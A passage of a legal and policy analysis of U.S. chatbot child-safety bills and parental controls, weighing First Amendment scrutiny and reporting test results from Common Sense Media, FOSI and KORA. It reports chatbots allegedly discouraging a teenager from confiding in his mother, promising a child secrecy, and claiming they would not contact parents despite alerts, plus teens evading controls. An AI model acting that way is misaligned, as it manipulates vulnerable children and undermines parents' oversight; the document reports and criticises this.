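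TechFreedom bases its argument on the reader's right to receive ideas, starting with the part of the question that Conway left open. This approach fits how people use chatbots, and it avoids the odd result that a paragraph about abortion or taxes loses protection because a machine composed it. But the Court's cases on the right to receive information usually involved a human speaker. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody*, asking whether a platform that leaves moderation to an AI tool is still expressing anything of its own.

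Courts seem more likely than not to protect ordinary informational answers from chatbots. People choose how to train and instruct these systems, users' own messages are clearly speech, and a government that could freely censor chatbot answers could control much of what the public reads. The case for protection is weaker when a companion chatbot tells a lonely child it loves them, because a court may see that as a product's conduct rather than an exchange of ideas.

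A 2026 case over an AI law did little to answer this question. The AI company xAI failed to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) reports that the judge held xAI could not claim irreparable harm after waiting almost three months to sue. More cases will come, because there are nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in the states, according to Ambrose (2026) in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*.

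### The GUARD Act as a test case

The GUARD Act, the Senate bill that R Street opposes, shows how much depends on the level of scrutiny because it includes an age check, a ban and two content offences. Its lead sponsors are Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The Judiciary Committee replaced the bill's whole text before sending it to the full Senate on May 11, 2026, and the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) contains both versions.

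| Provision | Text of October 2025 | Text of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove their age | Everyone who uses a chatbot | Everyone who uses an AI companion |
| Sexual offence | Offering a chatbot that "poses a risk" of drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct | Offering a chatbot that engages minors in such conduct or describes it to them erotically |
| Violence offence | Offering a chatbot that encourages or promotes suicide, self-injury or imminent violence | Offering a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors into these acts or homicide |
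| Largest fine for each offence | $100,000 | $250,000 |

R Street's complaint about age checks for every chatbot user therefore fits the old text better than the new one. The new text still defines companions broadly. To count as one, a chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. It must also persistently express affection, handle the user's "emotional disclosures", or present itself as a lasting character. A general assistant that comforts a teenager after a break-up could arguably qualify.

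The bill has been on the Senate's calendar since May. A Senate committee has also advanced four child-safety proposals, some of them about chatbots, that compete with a package the House has already passed (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). As of mid-November, senators still hoped to pass online safety legislation through the annual defence policy bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). It is unclear whether the GUARD Act would be included.

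The ban on companion chatbots would require a company to block any user whom its age check identified as under 18, even if a parent approved. If a chatbot's output is speech, the ban looks content-based, although the government would defend it as a rule about product design. An official can tell whether a chatbot expresses affection only by reading what it writes, and fictional characters are a traditional form of expression.

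The ban would probably fail under strict scrutiny. The government would have to prove that companions harm minors, and that parental controls, a parental-consent rule or a ban limited to sexual companions would not work as well. COPA failed this test, and the GUARD Act gives parents less say, since COPA left them free to show their children whatever they liked. The ban would be much easier to defend under intermediate scrutiny. Congress could point to an important interest and to the general chatbots that minors could still use, and the existence of parental controls would not by itself defeat the ban. A judge might still object that the ban applies equally to a 17-year-old playing a role-playing game and an eight-year-old with a chatbot boyfriend.

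Companies would have to require an account for every companion user, freeze existing accounts until the holders proved they were adults, and repeat the age check periodically. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. Companies could verify age with an identity document, a bank record, age information held by an app store or operating system, or any other commercially reasonable method. They could not sell or share the data.

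Whether the age check is constitutional depends on whether the ban is. If Congress may keep minors away from companion chatbots, *Paxton* suggests that adults have no right to avoid proving their age, and the check would easily pass intermediate scrutiny. It allows more methods of verification than the Texas law, and the government would have to prove a violation, a feature Thomas used to distinguish the Texas law from COPA. If minors have a right to use companion chatbots, the burden on adults is no longer incidental to a valid age limit. Strict scrutiny would then apply to the content-based scheme, and the check would probably be struck down along with the ban.

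*Paxton* helps the government most on the sexual offence, which covers all chatbots. So far as the offence reaches harmful-to-minors material, it needs only a rational basis because it restricts minors directly, and it would also survive intermediate or strict scrutiny. But the bill leaves out most of the test that COPA and Texas used. It does not require that the material be patently offensive for minors or lack serious value for them. It could therefore cover an erotic scene that a chatbot helps a 17-year-old write for a serious novel. That scene is protected speech, so a court should apply strict scrutiny, which the provision might fail because the offence could be defined more narrowly. Intermediate scrutiny would probably allow the provision to cover somewhat more speech than necessary.

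Most of the violence offence raises little difficulty, because the First Amendment doesn't protect soliciting a crime or inciting imminent violence. The part covering suicide is harder to defend, because suicide is generally not a crime. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court struck down a state ban on encouraging or advising suicide but kept the ban on assisting it. The committee's change from "encourages" and "promotes" to "solicits, induces, or coerces" makes the bill easier to defend under that distinction, and limiting it to minors also helps. This provision has the best chance of passing even strict scrutiny, because parental controls are a poor substitute for stopping a chatbot from urging a child to die. It would easily pass intermediate scrutiny.

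The two offences could bring back some of what the committee removed. A company that runs a general chatbot would have no duty to check ages, but it could be fined $250,000 if it recklessly let the chatbot hold erotic conversations with minors. To avoid the fine, the company could block sexual content for everyone or verify every user's age, and either choice would burden adults much as COPA would have.

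## Whether parental controls can do for chatbots what filters did for websites

The 2006 trial over COPA produced figures on how often filters blocked sexual pages. Nobody has published comparable figures for the parental controls on chatbots, but several groups tested the controls, or the chatbots themselves, in 2025 and 2026. Their results suggest that general-purpose chatbots now refuse explicit sexual requests from teenagers fairly reliably, while the alerts and safeguards for self-harm and emotional dependence are much less reliable.

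### What OpenAI and Meta offer parents

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT on September 29, 2025. According to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of OpenAI's announcement, a parent and a teenager must both agree to link their accounts. The teenager can end the link, but the parent is notified. Linked accounts receive extra limits on graphic content and on sexual or violent roleplay, which only the parent can lift. If software detects signs of self-harm, a small team reviews the case and alerts the parent if it sees acute distress. OpenAI warned that people could deliberately bypass the safeguards.

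In January 2026 OpenAI said it would apply limits for minors automatically, using software that estimates a user's age. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the fuller mode that followed in August. This mode starts automatically when users give an age between 13 and 17, or when the software estimates that they are under 18. Parents still need a linked account to receive alerts or change settings.

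Meta took a similar approach. Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, promised to let parents turn off one-on-one chats with AI characters, although Fortune (2025) noted that parents could not turn off Meta's AI assistant. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) announced in April that parents could see the topics their teenagers raised. According to Meta's help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, teenagers can now chat with the assistant but not with AI characters.

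| | ChatGPT | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| How parents get access | Parent and teenager link accounts | Parent supervises the teenager's Instagram or Messenger account |
| What parents can see | No conversations | Up to ten topics from the past seven days, but no messages or replies |
| What parents can turn off | ChatGPT at set hours, voice, images, memory and use of chats for training | AI characters, under the 2025 plan, but not the assistant |
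| Alerts | Self-harm, eating disorders, and account bans for violent activity | Suicide and self-harm alerts, still in development in April 2026 |

### How these controls differ from filters

Independent software makers and internet providers sold or gave away the filters in the COPA case. A parent who disliked one filter could switch to another that covered the same web. With chatbots, the company that runs the service also builds the controls, decides what parents may see, and often gains when children use the service more. California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a background paper for a March hearing, notes that no independent body checks whether children's safety tools work as advertised. Parents can buy outside tools such as Aura, which tells them when a child starts talking to an AI app, counts the messages and flags risky behavior. But the paper reports that Apple's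 privacy rules stop such apps from monitoring cellular data, so a child can pause the monitoring by turning off Wi-Fi.

Websites are also easier to filter than chatbots. A web page usually exists before a child visits it, so the filter's maker can inspect it and add it to a list. A chatbot writes a new reply each time, and whether the reply is harmful may depend on what the child wrote an hour earlier. For example, in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a test by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, ChatGPT did not respond romantically when a tester wrote "I want to kiss you", but it answered in the role of a partner when asked "Are you cheating on me?" A parent can still use an ordinary filter to block a whole chatbot, but this also blocks its useful replies.

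Children could get around a web filter by using a friend's computer, but they can get around chatbot controls without leaving the service, by opening an account with a false birth date. Common Sense Media ran about 1,000 prompts over seven days on accounts registered to 19-year-olds. The testers discussed middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that age in its replies but never switched on teen mode. Seven days may be too short to test a system that relies partly on patterns of use, but a plain statement of age should have been an easy case. Teenagers with linked accounts could also get around the parent's quiet hours by changing the time zone on their device.

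Children get around legal age limits too, so parental controls should be compared with an imperfect law. The California State Assembly paper cites a survey of 10,092 adolescents aged 11 to 15, in which 63.8 percent of those under 13 used social media despite the platforms' minimum age. It also reports that sign-ups for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose 1,400 percent within hours of Britain's Online Safety Act taking effect.

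In 2004 Justice Kennedy favored filters over COPA partly because they could block foreign pages, which the law could hardly reach. Chatbot controls lack this advantage over a law. OpenAI's settings cover only ChatGPT, and a teenager can switch to a foreign service or to a model that its developer has released for anyone to download and run. A model running on a home computer may have no account for a parent to link and no web page for a filter to block. American law has much the same gap, since prosecutors cannot easily reach foreign companies or recall a model that people have already copied.

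### How many parents use the controls

Most figures on parents' use of controls concern phones and social media. The California State Assembly paper reports that fewer than 1 percent of minors on Discord and Snapchat had a parent who used the monitoring tools, and that fewer than 10 percent of teenagers' Instagram accounts had supervision turned on at the end of 2022. Uptake is higher for controls built into devices. In a 2025 survey by the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a nonprofit whose members include Apple, Google and TikTok, 47 percent of parents used screen-time controls on smartphones and 35 percent used controls on game consoles.

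FOSI (2026) repeated the survey with about 1,000 parents and 1,000 children in each of the United States and Australia. Among families with smartphones, 49 percent had controls on the phone and 68 percent had at least one household rule. The 49 percent is close to the 54 percent use of filters that the Third Circuit found acceptable in 2008. But a chatbot's own controls are more like the tools inside Snapchat or Instagram, which had far lower uptake. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, list the number of linked ChatGPT accounts among the facts the public still lacks.

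Parents also have to know that their child uses a chatbot. In FOSI's survey, 27 percent of parents said their child had used generative AI in the past week, while 38 percent of children said they had. Pew Research Center's *What parents say about their teen’s AI use* (2026) found a similar gap, with 51 percent of American parents saying their teenager used chatbots and 64 percent of teenagers saying they did.

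Families who use parental controls tend to like them, and between 81 and 86 percent of FOSI's respondents said they worked. But satisfaction is weak evidence of protection, because parents can't see what the controls missed. The California paper quotes a 2023 review by Mariya Stoilova, Monica Bulger and Sonia Livingstone, who found only one study that compared children's online experiences before and after their parents began using controls, and that study found no effect.

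### What the tests found

Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT high risk in October 2025, less than a month after OpenAI released its parental controls. In *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, Zhu tested the controls for FOSI with a simulated teenager's account and found problems with age checks, slow enforcement and risky content. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) dates the test to November 2025 and rightly cautions that it doesn't show how the current product performs.

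Common Sense Media tested the newer version with more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay in both periods. The built-in limits therefore worked well on sexual material, the subject of COPA, although they missed some subtler romantic exchanges.

The alerts did much worse. The testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parents and posed as teenagers in crisis for five minutes to an hour. Every conversation included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Common Sense then found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and some for longer, but it didn't say how many of each. It concluded that alerts depend on a history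 of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a message is. That is plausible but not proven, because the accounts that did produce alerts had also been linked for weeks.

On one of those older accounts, before the launch, testers sent 541 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource. The parent received two alerts, one three hours after the first such disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, 251 such prompts on another account produced two alerts, both within an hour of testing on those topics. A parent may need only one alert, and the later result is an improvement, but two accounts are too few to establish a rate. Common Sense also reports that some mental-health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes, so a faster system is possible.

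After the launch, ChatGPT urged teenagers to involve a trusted adult in 94 percent of the cases that needed a crisis resource, up from 87 percent. But it named a crisis hotline in 77 percent of the suicide and self-harm cases, down from 88 percent. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the teen mode may not have caused these changes.

KORA, a child-safety benchmark, covers more products but measures something different. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* reports on 11 apps. An AI system playing a child had four conversations with each app on each of 26 risks, such as grooming, self-harm and cheating at school, and another AI system graded each conversation 0, 1 or 2. Reviewers also made 22 checks of each app's design, including its settings and sign-up process. KORA combined the results into a score out of 100 and a grade from A to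 E for each app. No app earned an A, and 47 percent of the 1,144 conversations failed.

KORA tested each app with its default settings and no added guardrails. Its scores therefore reflect what a child encounters when parents have changed nothing, and are little help in judging how well parental controls work. The conversations were also too short to detect an attachment that builds over weeks. A low score indicates a risk, not harm to any particular child.

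An earlier KORA test of the models behind such apps is more relevant to parental settings. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that every model scored higher when testers told it the user was a child of a certain age. Scores rose by 26 points on average, but by only 14 for psychological and emotional safety. This suggests that a setting that gives the model a child's age could make it much safer for children. A company can also turn on such a setting by default, without waiting for a parent.

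### When the chatbot comes between child and parent

Critics of parental controls argue that chatbots can cause a kind of harm that filters never had to address. The California paper counts at least 11 lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm, including one over the death by suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine. His parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother and advised him to keep a noose out of his family's sight. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In a Texas suit filed in December 2024, a family alleges that a Character.AI chatbot encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself. The family also alleges that when he complained about his parents limiting his screen time, a chatbot replied that it could understand why some children kill their parents. Character.AI has since barred minors from open-ended chats.

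These are allegations, but testers have recorded milder versions of the same behavior. One app in KORA's study told a simulated lonely 10-year-old, "Secret's safe with me." ChatGPT told a Common Sense tester on a linked account that it would not contact the parents, even though alerts were on.

Unlike a pornographic page, a chatbot can talk a child out of telling a parent about what they have seen. This is a good reason not to rely on parents alone, especially where the teenager can end the link. It is a weaker reason for a content mandate, because a company required to prevent such replies would have to use much the same software that failed in the tests. A ban on AI companions avoids that problem by removing the conversations, at least for children who don't evade it.

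R Street and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, reply that bans ignore differences between families. Writing for ITIF, Ambrose argues that a feature that harms one child may help another, and that parents can adjust controls accordingly. A chatbot that celebrates a good test result is different from one that acts hurt when a child doesn't log in. Ambrose also cites a finding that one in eight adolescents use chatbots for mental-health advice, many of them in a country with too few professionals. He warns that a ban would take this support away.

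This is persuasive for ordinary uses such as homework, and for older teenagers. But families also differ in their ability to operate controls. The California State Assembly paper notes that optional tools favor parents with more time and more comfort with technology. Justice Breyer raised a similar concern about filters in 2004. The tools also don't improve steadily. Herlin found that several newer models from OpenAI, Google and xAI scored below older ones. Ambrose supports laws that make chatbots refer suicidal children to crisis services, rather than relying on parents in the most serious cases.

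### The CHATBOT Act

Congress could also require companies to build parental controls. Senators Ted Cruz, Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed this on April 28, 2026, in the *Children’s Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026), known as the CHATBOT Act. If a company knows that a user is under 13, it would have to make the user have a "family account" managed by a parent. For users aged 13 to 17, it would have to notify a parent, get the parent's consent and offer a family account.

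Under the bill, a family account would let parents limit time, turn off rewards and notifications, restrict the chatbot's memory, read all the child's conversations, and get an alert if the child tried to bypass the controls. Every setting would start at its most protective level. A teenager whose parent consented to chatbot use but declined the family account couldn't change those settings, and the bill doesn't say how many minutes a day the most protective time limit allows. The required settings don't include a content filter. The requirement covers only services whose primary function is providing a chatbot, so it arguably leaves out Meta AI inside Instagram.

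Some people who favor parental tools accept a duty of this kind. Ambrose wants legislation to give parents easy-to-use controls and praises the bill for emphasizing parents' role, but objects to the record of conversations because teenagers may need privacy to ask about their health or sexuality. Thierer, by contrast, prefers education and voluntary tools. According to the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), the bill would also have the Government Accountability Office report on how well the family settings work, which would help provide missing evidence.

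Two groups that usually oppose speech regulation reject the CHATBOT Act. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Mullin (2026) argues in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that the bill treats a high-school senior much like an eight-year-old and would create a store of intimate conversations that hackers and litigants would want. Reason Foundation objects in *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* that the bill would fix one design in law. It would rather encourage family accounts than punish companies that don't offer them.

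The privacy objection is strong, though EFF overstates how many teenagers it affects, because their parents may decline the family account. But a parent who only wants to loosen a time limit would have to open an account that also gives access to every conversation. Both groups predict companies would check everyone's age. The bill says it doesn't require age verification, but it holds companies responsible for what they should have known, so some would probably verify ages to be safe. Adults would then bear a burden much like the one COPA imposed.

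The COPA rulings don't settle whether Congress may require companies to build parental controls. Kennedy wrote about encouraging the use of filters and did not consider a law that forced companies to make them. The closest precedent is the *Playboy* case, which he relied on. There the Court preferred a rule requiring cable operators to block a channel for free if a household asked. Nobody in the case had challenged that rule. The Court's reasoning supports requiring a tool over imposing a ban, but it doesn't show that every required tool is constitutional.

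The COPA ruling gives less support to the CHATBOT Act's consent rule. Filters restricted less speech than COPA would have because they blocked nothing until a parent chose to use them. The CHATBOT Act would bar a 17-year-old from opening an account without a parent's consent, even to ask about history. In its 2011 ruling on violent video games, the Supreme Court doubted that states may keep minors from protected speech unless their parents consent first. A court could strike down the consent rule and keep a duty to offer controls to parents who want them.

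A company challenging the GUARD Act's ban on companions could cite the bill's required family accounts as a less restrictive means, even if the bill never passes. The failed alerts in the Common Sense test would help the government, but the government would also need evidence that a ban keeps teenagers off these services.
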